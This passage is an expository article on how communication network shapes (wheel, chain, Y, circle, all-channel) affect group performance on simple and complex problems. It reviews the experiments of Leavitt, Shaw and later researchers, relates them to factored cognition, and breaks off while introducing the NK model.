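# Communication network structure and collective performance on simple and complex problems

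## Networks, problems and divided reasoning: the basic terms

A group's communication network is the set of links through which its members can exchange messages or see each other's work, such as reporting lines and shared folders in an office. Experiments on these networks began in the late 1940s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the social psychologist Alex Bavelas and his students controlled who in a small group could pass notes to whom. Later researchers replaced the people with simulated problem-solvers. AI researchers now also have to choose who can communicate with whom when they split a piece of reasoning among many workers or copies of a model.

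Two decades of laboratory work did not settle whether a group solves problems better when everyone can talk to everyone. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) quotes a reviewer's verdict from 1968 that the research "has not produced consistent and cumulative results". Part of the trouble was vocabulary. Writers used "central" for two different properties of a network, and people still use "complex" for at least three properties of a problem.

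### Five shapes and how to measure them

A group of five is enough to show most of the differences between networks. In the wheel, one member, the hub, can exchange messages with the other four, who can write only to the hub. In the chain, members are arranged in a row and write only to their neighbors, so the two at the ends have one contact each. In the Y, one member has three contacts, one of whom has one further contact. The circle is a chain whose two ends can also write to each other, so everyone has two contacts and all positions are equivalent. In the all-channel network, everyone can write to everyone. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, a doctoral thesis under Bavelas, compared the circle, chain, Y and wheel. These four are a small selection, since five points can form 34 distinct graphs, 21 of which connect everyone, directly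 or through others.

Density is the share of possible links that exist. Five people have ten possible links, of which the wheel, chain and Y use four, the circle five, and the all-channel network all ten. Connecting five people takes at least four links. A connected network with the minimum number of links is called a tree. It has exactly one route between any two members, so losing any link splits the group.

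Average path length is the number of steps between two members, averaged over all pairs. In the wheel, the hub is one step from each of the four others, for a total of 4. Each rim member is one step from the hub and two from the other three, for a total of 7. The distances sum to 4 + 4 × 7 = 32, and dividing by the 20 ordered pairs gives an average of 1.6. In the circle, everyone is one step from two people and two steps from the other two, so the sum is 5 × 6 = 30 and the average is 1.5. The sums for the Y and the chain are 36 and 40, which give averages of 1.8 and 2. Network scientists call a network efficient when its average path length is short. The word describes how fast news can spread, and a group with an efficient network may still solve its problem badly.

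Centralization is the degree to which one member dominates the network. Freeman measures it by adding up how far each other member's centrality falls short of the most central member's, then dividing by the largest total shortfall possible in a network of that size. The result runs from 0 to 1. Centrality can be measured by a member's number of contacts, which Freeman links to activity in communication, or by how often the member lies on the shortest route between two others (betweenness), which he links to control over what others hear. A third measure is closeness to everyone else. By number of contacts, the Y has one member with three, one with two and three with one. The shortfalls are therefore 1, 2, 2 and 2, which total 7 out of a possible 12, giving a centralization of 0.58.

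| Shape | Density | Average path length | Centralization (contacts) | Centralization (betweenness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-channel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chain | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Bavelas and several mathematicians after him used "centrality" for compactness, meaning short distances throughout the network, while Leavitt and others used it for the dominance of one position. The wheel has the most dominance possible and the circle has none, yet the circle has shorter paths. The all-channel network is the most central of all by compactness but ties with the circle as the least central by dominance. Freeman describes this as a controversy that had run for twenty-five years, and readers of the older experiments have to check which meaning the experimenter used.

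Whether the wheel or the circle has the shorter average path also depends on group size. The average path length of a wheel with *n* members is 2 − 2/*n*, so it never reaches 2, whereas that of a circle grows roughly in proportion to *n*. The circle has the shorter paths in the five-person laboratory groups, but the wheel does with six members (1.67 against 1.8). With a hundred members, the averages are about 2 for the wheel and 25 for the circle.

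The remaining measure, clustering, is the probability that two contacts of the same person are also in contact with each other. It is zero in the wheel, chain, Y and circle, which contain no triangles, and one in the all-channel network. It is more useful for describing larger groups. Suppose twenty people sit in a ring, each in contact with the two nearest people on either side. For each person, half of the possible pairs of contacts are linked, so clustering is 0.5, and the average path length is about 2.9. Members will then hear much of the same information from more than one neighbour. A few links across the ring would greatly shorten the paths but leave most of the triangles in place. A network with high clustering and short paths is called a small-world network.

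All these quantities describe the communication open to members, and a group can leave links unused. Leavitt pointed out that five people with seven links between them could ignore three and work as a chain. Likewise, an all-channel group can work as a wheel by agreeing to send everything through one person. Extra links do not reduce what a group of ideal members could achieve. If they do harm, the cause must lie in how real members use them: the time they spend getting organized, the messages they have to read, or how readily they copy each other.

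### Pooling, searching in parallel, dividing the work

Which of these harms can arise depends on what the members are doing, and researchers have studied groups in three quite different situations, all called group problem-solving.

In a pooling task each member holds a different piece of the information needed for one answer. Leavitt gave each of five people a card with five symbols out of a set of six. Each card lacked a different symbol, and the group had to find the one symbol that all the cards shared. Four cards rule out four symbols and leave two candidates, so the group needs every card. Members send facts along the links, either singly or in bundles collected from others, and then send the answer. Each of Leavitt's groups played fifteen rounds. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* presents the design as a simplified model of government and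 business organizations, in which people assemble information, decide, and then issue orders.

Leavitt also calculated the fewest messages and the least time a group could need. Gathering the facts of *n* members with one member takes at least *n* − 1 messages, and sending the answer back out takes another *n* − 1. The minimum is 2(*n* − 1), or eight for five people, whatever the shape of the network. The minimum time does depend on the shape. If each message takes one unit of time and a member can write only one at a time, the wheel needs five units, one for the four rim members to write to the hub at once and four for the hub to answer them. In the circle, neighbours can swap what they know simultaneously, so everyone can have all five cards after three units, but this takes fourteen messages. In Leavitt's experiment, however, the circle groups never settled on a consistent procedure, while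 the wheel groups did.

In parallel search, every member works on the whole problem and can see some of the others' solutions, as when five engineers each design a complete bridge and look at their neighbours' drawings. A link carries a whole candidate solution, usually with some indication of how good it is. In a pooling task, a person who receives a fact adds it to the facts they already have, but an engineer who adopts a neighbour's bridge drops their own, which leaves the group with one fewer design. Parallel search therefore involves a trade-off between exploration (trying new solutions) and exploitation (using or copying the best one known). Fast communication speeds up exploitation but can also end exploration early.

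In divided labour, each member works on a different part, and someone must put the parts together. Members use the links to send assignments, finished parts, and warnings about how one part limits another. For example, the engineer who designs a bridge's deck tells the engineer who designs the piers how much the deck will weigh. Parts do not fit together when there are too few links, but too many links make everyone spend time reading about parts that do not concern them.

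An experiment in one of these situations is weak evidence about the others. A hub collects symbols quickly, but its messages do not overwrite anything, so we can infer little from this about whether a group of designers should all watch the same leader.

### What makes a problem complex

The usual summary of the field is that centralized networks suit simple problems and decentralized ones suit complex problems, but whether that is true depends a good deal on what "complex" means.

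Complexity can mean that there is more information to process. Adding up ten thousand figures is complex only in this sense, since anyone can add any block and the block totals add up to the grand total. Each member's share of the work still depends on their position in the network. In Leavitt's wheel, the hub reads four cards while each rim member reads one short answer, so if every card doubles in length, nearly all of the extra reading falls on the hub.

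It can also mean that the problem has many local optima, that is, solutions that no single small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. A common picture for this is a landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is the quality of that solution. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, distinguish smooth landscapes with a single peak, rugged ones with many, and the "needle", a lone peak on flat ground. Ruggedness arises when the value of one choice depends on other choices. Consider a bakery that must choose between a small and a large oven, and between selling over the counter and selling to restaurants. With the small oven and the counter it earns 5. With the large oven and the restaurants it earns 8. Either mixture earns 3, because the restaurants want more bread than the small oven can bake and the counter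 cannot sell what the large one produces. A baker who starts at 5 and tries one change at a time will see a loss in both directions and stay put. (The NK model, the standard generator of such landscapes in simulations, sets ruggedness through the number of other choices that bear on each one.)

Connecting everyone can lead to worse results on this kind of problem. If five bakers search in parallel and the best result so far is 5, an all-channel network lets them all see it at once, and if they all copy it, nobody is left near the 8. Researchers call this premature convergence, in which the group settles on one solution before finding a better one within its reach. Hemmatian and colleagues summarize the literature as showing that densely connected groups do best on smooth landscapes, while networks with longer paths gain the advantage as ruggedness increases because they preserve a wider range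 of solutions. The researchers therefore warn against prescribing one network structure for every group.

The last meaning concerns parts that constrain each other, and it applies when a group divides the problem. Suppose one partner in the bakery chooses the oven and the other chooses the customers. Neither can find the better arrangement alone, since each sees only a loss from changing their own half. They reach the payoff of 8 if one of them can say "I will buy the large oven if you sign up the restaurants", and for that they need a link, either direct or through a third person who understands both halves. The payoffs are the same as before, but while five bakers searching in parallel may do better when they hear less from each other, two partners dividing the decisions for one bakery need to hear more.

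A researcher can therefore make a task harder in one way and leave it easy in the others. Longer cards overload a hub without creating any local optima, and the bakery has only four possible arrangements.

### Reasoning as a tree

Factored cognition also relies on divided labour. It is the hypothesis that workers who each see little of a hard problem can solve it together by completing many small tasks. *Factored Cognition*, a project page of the research organization Ought, describes the contributions as "small and mostly context-free", from agents "who don't know the big picture". Its idealized form is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". The researcher Beth Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), explains it as the answer a person would give if they could put sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could put sub-questions to further copies, and so on. In the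 version in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a separate instance of the person handles each sub-question in a separate workspace. This is a communication network in which workers send questions down the links and answers back up, with no link between two workers on neighbouring sub-questions. With four sub-questions and no further division, it has the same shape as the five-person wheel. If the person at the top asks two sub-questions and each of those workers asks two more, there are seven workers and six links, and two workers at the bottom of different branches are four steps apart. A worker who finds something that matters to the other branch can only include it in an answer, and it reaches that branch only if the worker above sees why it matters and passes it on.

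## Pooling scattered facts: the wheel, chain and circle experiments

The five-person wheel is a small tree of this kind. Leavitt measured how people worked in one, although they passed raw facts to the hub rather than answers to sub-questions. Five students sat around a circular table, with partitions that kept them from seeing each other, and were not allowed to talk. They wrote on cards and pushed them through slots, either directly to the next booth or through a layered box in the middle of the table to someone further round. The experimenter made a wheel or a chain by blocking some of the slots. Each booth had its own colour of card, so students always knew who had written a message.

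A card showing the student's symbols for the trial hung on the booth wall. Below it were six switches, one for each symbol, wired to lamps in the observer's room. A trial ended when all five students had thrown a switch, whether or not they had chosen the right symbol.

The subjects were 100 MIT undergraduates, with five groups assigned to each of the four patterns. Each student first solved four practice problems alone, with all five cards in view. The groups then worked through their fifteen trials in about fifty minutes. They had been told that they were competing with other teams for the shortest time.

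### One trial, message by message

In the first trial the common symbol was the plus sign. Suppose that member A's card lacked the triangle, B's the diamond, C's the asterisk, D's the circle and E's the square. Many students worked out that they could write down the one symbol they lacked instead of copying the five they had, a shortcut that Leavitt called elimination.

In a wheel with C as the hub, A, B, D and E each write their missing symbol to C. C adds its own missing symbol, the asterisk, crosses all five off the list of six, and is left with the plus sign. C then writes "plus" to each of the others in turn. This takes eight messages, the minimum, and five units of time.

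The circle's three-unit solution needs a more complicated plan. In the first unit, D and E swap cards, B and C swap cards, and A writes to E. In the second, C and D swap all their information, A and B do the same, and E sends everything E has to A, who can now solve the problem. In the third, D and E swap again, and so do B and C.

| Member | Cards known after unit 1 | After unit 2 | After unit 3 |
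|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | all five | all five |
| B | B, C | A, B, C | all five |
| C | B, C | B, C, D, E | all five |
| D | D, E | B, C, D, E | all five |
| E | A, D, E | A, D, E | all five |

Nobody sends an answer in this scheme, because everyone can eventually work it out. The scheme takes fourteen messages and a good deal of coordination. For example, A has to write to E, then to B, then to nobody, while B has to write to C, then A, then C again. All positions in a circle are alike, so students can't tell from their position which of these parts to play. Each student could also see only which slots were open in their own booth.

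Counted the same way, the Y needs four units and the chain five, both with eight messages. The Y is a unit faster because its two best-connected members can swap the information they have gathered and then both send out the answer. In the chain, the middle member has all the cards after two units but must then write to one side before the other, so the person at the far end of the second side gets the answer in the fifth unit.

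Leavitt therefore expected the circle to be capable of the greatest speed, but cautioned that the psychology of working in a pattern might keep a group from reaching its maximum speed.

### What the groups did

The wheel groups found the hub routine by the fourth or fifth trial and kept to it. The Y groups took slightly longer to settle on their most central member. The chain groups were slower still, and in some of them a member next to the middle was still working out the answer in the last few trials. The circle groups never found a routine, and most of their members reported that they kept sending messages until they received an answer or could work one out.

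| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum time (units) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors, all fifteen trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors, last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

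The speed result is weaker than it looks. Times varied widely within a pattern, with chain groups taking from 28 to 220 seconds on the fifteenth trial. Only one measure of speed, each group's fastest trial, gave a statistically significant difference between the circle and the wheel. Leavitt concluded that "we have not really tested patterns for differences in speed", since groups spent most of each trial writing and passing cards. His time units were also crude. Some students wrote several messages before sending any, and some sent two at once with both hands, which would help a hub with four identical answers to deliver.

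The evidence on message counts is much stronger. All five wheel groups completed at least one trial with eight messages, while no circle group completed a trial with fewer than sixteen. Over fifteen trials, the wheel groups sent about 101 messages carrying facts about the cards, compared with 283 in the circle. A perfectly organized group would need only 60.

One confused group inflates the wheel's error count. Its members were sending the symbols they were missing, but the man at the hub did not understand this shortcut and mistook the symbols for answers. He threw the matching switch and passed the wrong symbol on. The group corrected this after a few trials, so the last eight trials are the better comparison.

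Errors spread because each wrong symbol is missing from exactly one of the five cards, so only one member can tell from their own card that it is impossible. If the hub in the example above sends out "diamond", B can object, but A, D and E have no reason to doubt it and will throw the wrong switch, so the hub's one mistake shows up as four. Circle members, who received messages from two neighbours, sent more messages pointing out that an answer could not be right. They eventually corrected 61% of their errors, against 37% in the chain and 38% in the Y, although they also had far more errors to correct.

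### Who led, and who enjoyed it

After the last trial, and before they could talk, the students answered a questionnaire. One question was whether their group had a leader. In the wheel, 23 of 25 students named the hub and nobody named anyone else. In the Y, 17 named the member with three contacts, and in the chain, 12 named the person in the middle. In the circle, about half the members named no leader, and the others' choices were spread over all five positions.

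The experimenter had not appointed any of these leaders, and not all of them wanted the job. In some chain groups the middle student tried to avoid it by passing all the information to a neighbour for a decision. Students at the edges of the network made most of the suggestions about how to organize, since they could see that they were at a dead end and had little else to do while they waited. The central students sent more of the orders and requests for information.

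Enjoyment followed position closely. The wheel's hub rated the job at 97 out of 100 on average, while the four rim positions averaged between 20 and 43. In the Y, the central student gave 95 and the one at the end of the long arm gave 31. The two ends of the chain averaged 45 and 24, against 70 to 83 for the three positions between them. All the circle positions averaged between 58 and 71. The wheel had the most satisfied individuals in the experiment but the lowest overall average, because only its hub rated the job highly.

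Circle members liked their jobs but had a low opinion of their groups. They were the least confident that their answers were right. When asked how the group could improve, they mostly said that it should plan or organize. Very few of them had acted on this, and the five circle groups sent a total of 15 messages about organization, compared with 45 in the wheel groups, which needed them less. Students on the rim of the wheel rated their group well but their own part in it badly.

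A group of graduate students who tried the chain showed the same frustration more openly, perhaps because they knew the experimenter. The two at the ends pulled down the partition between them, talked aloud despite the rule against it and flicked their switches at random. The student in the middle stayed interested and efficient.

Leavitt traced all this to centrality, using a measure of Bavelas's that divides the sum of all the distances in the network by one member's total distance to the others. In the wheel, the hub scores 32/4 = 8 and each rim member scores 32/7, or about 4.6. The differences between the most central member's score and everyone else's add up to 0 for the circle, 7.4 for the chain, 9.8 for the Y and 13.6 for the wheel. Message traffic and enjoyment both fall in that order, from the circle to the wheel.

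He explains the link by arguing that members learn their roles from where answers come from. If everyone sends messages sensibly, a wheel's hub always has the answer first, so the members on the rim soon learn to wait for it. In a chain, a neighbour can get the answer at the same time as the middle member, which makes the roles harder to learn. In a circle, anyone might be first on a given trial, so members have no consistent pattern to learn from. Students who depend on someone else's answer then send fewer messages, check less and enjoy themselves less.

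### Organizing the group and doing the task

These results combine two effects that Guetzkow and Simon set out to separate in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955). A network affects both how a group performs its task and how the group organizes itself to do so. The calculated minimum times reflect only the first effect, since they assume the group already knows its routine. The measured trial times also include any delay caused by remaining confusion about the routine.

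A circle group can do anything a chain group can by leaving one link unused, and a well-run chain matches a well-run wheel at eight messages and five units. A well-run circle can therefore match a wheel too, so the circle's handicap on this task must lie largely in getting organized rather than in moving cards around.

The chain and the wheel have the same theoretical minimum for both time and messages, yet the chain groups organized later, sent more messages and had slower best trials. In a footnote, Leavitt mentions unpublished work with Sidney Smith in which groups had an incentive to save messages rather than time. Under that incentive both the circle and the chain solved the problem in the fewest messages possible, so circle groups could find the eight-message routine when they had a reason to look for it. Under time pressure some extra messages made sense, since the three-unit plan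 needs fourteen, but even the best circle trials averaged nearly twenty.

More practice does not guarantee that a group will find a routine. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Groups in a star (another name for the wheel) developed a central organization. Groups in which everyone could write to everyone mostly had each member write to all the others. In a third network, the "slash", each member could reach several others but not all, and the groups appeared completely disorganized.

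A likely reason is that the star and the all-channel network each allow a rule that members can follow without knowing anything about the rest of the group. In the star, members write to the only person they can reach, and in the all-channel network they write to everybody. With Leavitt's cards, writing to everybody would take twenty messages, four from each of the five members, but nobody would have to agree on a leader. A partly connected network allows neither rule, so its members have to find out who can reach whom and then divide up the roles.

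### Why a centre helps here

The hub's work in this task is almost mechanical. Anyone who has the five missing symbols can find the answer by crossing them off the list. The order in which the cards arrive does not matter, and no card contradicts another. A second person could catch a mistake but could not improve on a correct answer. The answer is a single symbol, so it is as easy to send out as the facts were to collect.

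Centralising the deduction also leaves fewer chances for a mistake, because only one person has to make it. In the circle every member may try, often with partly processed sets of other people's symbols. Leavitt suspected that this "over-information", too much material reaching too many people under time pressure, caused the circle's errors, although he could not tell from his records whether a student had made a mistake or copied it from a neighbour.

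The arrangement works because the hub has little to read and nothing to judge, an advantage that disappears on harder tasks. Even here, the group depended on the hub's understanding, as the muddled wheel group found. The spread of the elimination shortcut may point to a similar drawback. At least one member found the shortcut in fourteen of the twenty groups. Among those groups, all five members adopted it in both circle groups, but in only one of the five chain groups, one of the four wheel groups and none of the three Y groups. One wheel member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. Leavitt left open whether some patterns are more receptive to a member's good idea, and fourteen groups are too few to say.

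## Why the centre fails on harder tasks

Leavitt's hub only had to cross symbols off a list. For *Some effects of problem complexity upon problem solution efficiency* (1954), the social psychologist Marvin Shaw kept the wheel and the circle but gave the groups arithmetic problems. The result reversed, and the circle groups were both faster and more accurate than the wheel groups.

*Communications and Group Decision-Making* (Hiltz, 1975), a review of these experiments written with early computer conferencing in mind, gives a typical problem. A small company is moving 12 desks, 48 chairs and 12 typewriters to a new office and wants to know how many trucks it needs to do it in one trip. One truck holds 3 desks, 25 chairs or 12 typewriters. Each member of a three-person group would usually start with two of these six facts. The desks need four trucks, the chairs two and the typewriters one, so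 the answer is seven.

In a wheel of three, this problem takes four messages, the same as a symbol problem, but the hub also has to match each quantity with the right capacity, divide, round up and add. The number 12 appears three times among the six facts, with a different meaning each time, so if a member sends only "12", the hub can't tell what it refers to.

### Saturation and independence

Shaw explained the reversal with two ideas. The first is saturation, which happens when the person at one position in the network is overloaded by the combined work of reading messages, writing them and solving the problem.

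Suppose that in the truck problem Ann has the numbers of desks and chairs, Bob has the truck's capacity for each, and Carol has the number of typewriters and the truck's capacity for them. If Carol is the hub of a wheel, Ann and Bob need each other's numbers to work out the trucks for desks and chairs, but they cannot write to each other. They send all four numbers to Carol and wait while she does three divisions and an addition. If Ann and Bob can write to each other, Bob sends his capacities to Ann, she works out that the desks and chairs need six trucks, and Carol adds the one truck needed for the typewriters. Both methods take four messages, but in the second Carol does one division instead of three.

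A hub also has to deal with questions. If Ann forgets to say which number refers to the chairs, Carol must ask her and wait for the reply. Meanwhile, Bob may be asking whether there is an answer yet. As long as the hub can keep up, these interruptions matter little, and the group gains from having one person do the reasoning. Once messages arrive faster than the hub can handle them, they pile up and everyone waits. We would therefore expect the same wheel to do well with symbols and badly with arithmetic. Some systems of language models have the same arrangement, with one model, the orchestrator, assigning and collecting work as the hub.

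*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence*, a later paper, describes the same trade-off, in which a centralized network almost guarantees that someone at its core can access all the critical information, but the core can easily become a bottleneck instead of a useful filter.

Shaw's second idea, independence, is about motivation and refers to the freedom of action that a position allows. People on the rim of a wheel can act only through the hub. On this account, they become bored and dissatisfied because they have little chance to achieve anything or be recognized for it, and their speed and accuracy suffer. Leavitt's rim members, who rated their jobs far below the hub's, fit this description. As Hiltz presents the argument, though, low morale harms performance most on simple symbol problems, where the wheel usually does best anyway.

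### The tally of 1964

By 1964 there were enough experiments for Shaw to count how often each type of network had performed better. He grouped the wheel, chain and Y as centralized, and the circle and all-channel network as decentralized. Each comparison he counted was a difference between two averages in a published experiment.

| | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Centralized groups faster | 14 | 0 |
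| Decentralized groups faster | 4 | 18 |
| Centralized groups sent more messages | 0 | 1 |
| Decentralized groups sent more messages | 18 | 17 |
| Centralized groups made more errors | 0 | 6 |
| Decentralized groups made more errors | 9 | 1 |
| No difference in errors | 1 | 3 |
| Centralized groups more satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Decentralized groups more satisfied | 7 | 10 |

The usual claim that complex problems call for decentralized networks is based on the results for time. Decentralized groups sent more messages in 35 of 36 comparisons, but they still finished complex problems sooner every time. The extra messages took less time than the centralized groups lost by working through a hub. The evidence on errors points the same way but is much weaker. There were only ten comparisons on complex problems, and the centralized groups made more errors in six of them.

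The satisfaction counts help distinguish between Shaw's two explanations. Members of decentralized groups were usually happier on both simple and complex problems, so unhappiness on the rim can't by itself explain why the speed advantage shifted to these groups on complex problems. It could still contribute if harder problems need more thought from the people on the rim, since a bored member would then hurt the group more. Saturation explains the reversal without this extra assumption.

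In a count like this, a difference of two seconds counts as much as a difference of two minutes, and the comparisons are not independent because several can come from one experiment. Later writers disagree about how many experiments Shaw covered. Hiltz gives 18, and Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt (2023), in *Shared language in the team network-performance association*, give 36, which is also the number of comparisons for time.

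The column for complex problems also mixes quite different tasks, including arithmetic, arranging words, constructing sentences and discussion problems. The truck problem is harder than a symbol problem because there is more to work out, but it has no local optima. Anyone with all six facts can check the answer, whereas a discussion problem may have no answer to check. In all the simple problems, members had to identify a common symbol, letter, number or colour.

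### Finding words for ambiguous objects

Even an identification task can be hard if members have trouble describing what they see. *Communication and learning in task-oriented groups* (Christie, Luce and Macy, 1952) describes MIT experiments in which some groups had to identify marbles. Some of the marbles were "noisy", with several colours mixed together. According to Reagans and colleagues, teams needed a shared language to identify these marbles correctly. Teams that developed one became more accurate, and teams in decentralized networks were more likely to develop one.

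If one member writes "greenish, cloudy" and another writes "pale blue with streaks", the hub of a wheel has to guess whether they mean the same marble. The two members cannot ask each other, as neighbours in a circle can, and if the hub guesses wrong, they may never learn of the misunderstanding.

Ambiguous messages cause a difficulty separate from saturation. The hub may have no more messages to read than before and the same simple deduction to make, but it can combine the messages incorrectly, even with plenty of time, because they no longer have one clear meaning. Letting members send questions back and forth helps here, though it would waste time with Leavitt's plain symbols.

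### Short sessions and untrained groups

The main criticism of these experiments was that they were too short. Shane (1976), in *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks*, points out that sessions generally ran to sixty problems or fewer. People learning a task typically improve slowly, then quickly, and then settle at a steady rate. If an experiment ends before a group reaches the steady rate, the results mostly reflect how far the group has got in learning the task.

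In the late 1960s, Burgess rewarded four-person groups for working fast and kept them working until their speed levelled off. Wheel and circle groups levelled off at similar speeds, the wheels after 200 to 300 problems and the circles after 500 to 600. If the experiment had stopped at fifteen problems, or even sixty, both would still have been at an early stage and the wheel would have been ahead.

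Shane then built a computer simulation of the same kind of group in a circle and in an all-channel network. The simulated members chose messages and recipients partly at random and became more likely to repeat choices that had worked. The two networks again reached similar speeds and numbers of messages in the long run, but the all-channel groups needed fewer problems to reach those levels. Shane checked the model against Burgess's results for the circle, so its agreement with them is not independent support.

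Burgess used simple problems, and Shane simulated Leavitt's symbol task, which is also simple, so their results undermine the simple-problem column of Shaw's table more than the complex-problem column. The wheel's 14 to 4 lead on simple problems may reflect little more than its getting organized sooner. On complex problems, the circle was ahead within short sessions even though it is harder to organize, and longer practice might well have widened its lead. Longer practice might also have helped the wheel, if the people on the rim had learned to send the hub half-finished calculations in place of raw facts. We cannot tell from Burgess's experiment which of these would happen.

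The groups also started with less help than most working teams have. Hiltz notes that experimenters did not show members the whole network, suggest a way of organizing or allow time to discuss one. Most real teams know at least who reports to whom, and can call a meeting. Shane cites a researcher named Marshall, who talked to subjects after a series of experiments in the early 1960s and found that many still did not fully understand which network they had been in, what the best behaviour in it was, or how their own actions affected the group.

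Other critics thought the network was the wrong thing to look at. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* had already argued that a network affects a group mainly by making it easier or harder to organize. In 1960, Mulder studied how groups actually made their decisions. Some of his circle groups developed a highly centralized way of deciding, with one member acting as the hub, and they were faster than wheel groups that had not. A circle's success therefore does not show that its members shared the reasoning equally. They may have chosen their own hub, which the wheel does not allow, and picked someone better suited to the job than the person the experimenter happened to seat in the middle.

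Shaw replied that this evidence was only a correlation. Well-organized groups were fast, but they may have become organized because they were already good at the task. A 1958 experiment by Schein gave this reply some support. Organization and efficiency were perfectly correlated by the end, but the groups had become efficient before they became organized. Mulder's comparison still shows that the links alone don't determine how a group decides, since his fast circles and slow wheels went against the usual pattern for their networks.

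Larger groups did not give clearer results. *Subject Performance in Two Six-Man Communication Network Experiments* describes perhaps the first groups of six in such networks. The subjects' behaviour cast doubt on the idea of "optimal organizational behavior", even in a very simple situation. This makes it harder to compare networks by waiting until every group has found its best routine. By 1961, the reviewers Glanzer and Glaser had already described the area as "worked not only exhaustively but to exhaustion".

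### The symbol task with abstract figures

Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt used Leavitt's 1949 design but replaced its six symbols, such as plus signs and asterisks, with six tangrams, which are abstract figures made by arranging seven geometric pieces. The rules and the deduction stayed the same, but describing the figures became the main difficulty because they have no standard names like "plus".

In *Team Network and Performance*, an earlier summary of work with 77 teams, Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt call this an unstructured problem, meaning one without a defined set of solutions. Each round has exactly one correct figure, but the choice of names is open-ended. People can describe each figure in many ways and have to find out by trial and error which descriptions their teammates understand.

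The teams communicated by typing messages on computers, each sent to one teammate. They had 75 minutes for fifteen rounds, and after every round the screen showed whether all five members had chosen correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four networks. Two were the wheel and the fully connected network. The other two each had a pair of central members, called brokers, who could both write to the remaining three members. Those three could not write to one another. The brokers could write to each other in only one of these two networks.

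To measure shared language, the researchers used software that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. They averaged the lists in each message and calculated how similar each message was to the next. A team whose members keep using the same or related terms scores close to 1. The researchers estimated that shared language grew fastest in the teams with connected brokers and slowest in the wheel. They then estimated how much a given increase in shared language raised the number of correct answers.

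| Network | Links out of 10 | Growth of shared language with practice | Effect of shared language on accuracy | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected brokers | 7 | 0.031 | 13.6 | 1 |
| Wheel | 4 | 0.011 | 13.2 | 2 |
| Disconnected brokers | 6 | 0.022 | 10.3 | 3 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 0.026 | 2.7 | 4 |

The two middle columns give regression coefficients. If the second set are changes in log-odds, as is usual for this type of model, then an increase of 0.05 in the shared-language score (about one standard deviation) nearly doubles a member's odds of being right in the wheel but raises them by only about 14 percent in the fully connected network. The differences in this column between the wheel and the two broker networks are not statistically significant.

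The fully connected teams quickly came to talk alike, but this helped them little. Reagans and colleagues give the example of "bunny". People tend to see a rabbit in at least three of the six figures. In a fully connected team, one person's "bunny" soon reaches everyone through several routes and stays in use, even though it doesn't tell the team which figure is meant. In a wheel, the members on the rim don't see each other's messages, so they keep using their own names for longer. One may write "chief" and another "peace sign". If someone comes up with "graduate", which fits only one of the figures, the hub can choose it and pass it on. The hub is useful here for comparing alternatives, whereas Leavitt's was useful for collecting facts.

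*Team talk* describes how colleagues develop jargon to codify their shared experience, which lets them exchange more information per message. But this depends on everyone attaching the same meaning to a term. The researchers' measure cannot distinguish a useful term from an ambiguous one that everybody repeats, which may partly explain why similar scores went with such different accuracy.

The advantage of the connected brokers also fits Shaw's explanation. Two people can share the reading and ask each other about doubtful descriptions, while the other three still develop names separately. However, Reagans and colleagues did not test whether saturation played any part. They attribute the advantage to the extra routes, which help the team agree on terms, and to the missing links, which keep enough variety among the names it considers.

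There are reasons for caution about the ranking. Of the 77 teams, 32 did not finish all fifteen rounds, though these teams were not noticeably concentrated in one network, and the researchers controlled for the round in which a team broke down. The differences between networks are also small compared with the variation among teams and rounds. Before any adjustment, being in the fully connected network has a correlation of −0.09 with accuracy, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. The ranking comes from a model that adjusts for practice, the difficulty of particular figures and shared language itself.

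These results are hard to reconcile fully with the older ones. In the marble experiments, decentralized groups were more likely to develop a shared language, and accuracy improved with it. The tangram teams also developed a shared language faster in the fully connected network than in the wheel, but the fully connected teams were the least accurate of all. Shaw's strongest result concerned time, whereas this comparison concerns accuracy, for which his evidence was always weaker. His decentralized category also included the circle, where each member hears from only two others, so a name would take more steps to spread than in a fully connected network. The typed messages may also have helped the wheel, because the hub could scroll back through them during a round instead of having to remember who had said what.

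Choosing names one at a time is hard because how well each one works depends on the others. "Rabbit" is a good name for the fifth figure as long as nobody is using "bunny" for the fourth. A team that has already settled on "bunny" may call the three figures "bunny", "bunny rabbit" and "rabbit", when it would do better to drop all three names and start again.

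## Complex problems as rugged landscapes

A team that has settled on three kinds of rabbit must change several names at once to do better. The same difficulty arises in evolution, where a mutation that helps alongside some genes can be harmful alongside others. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model to study this difficulty, and organizational researchers later adopted it.

### How the model works

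A solution in the NK model consists of N yes-or-no choices, written as a string of ones and zeros. Each choice makes a contribution to the value of the whole, and the size of that contribution depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. The total value is the average of the contributions:

F(s) = (1/N) Σ f_i

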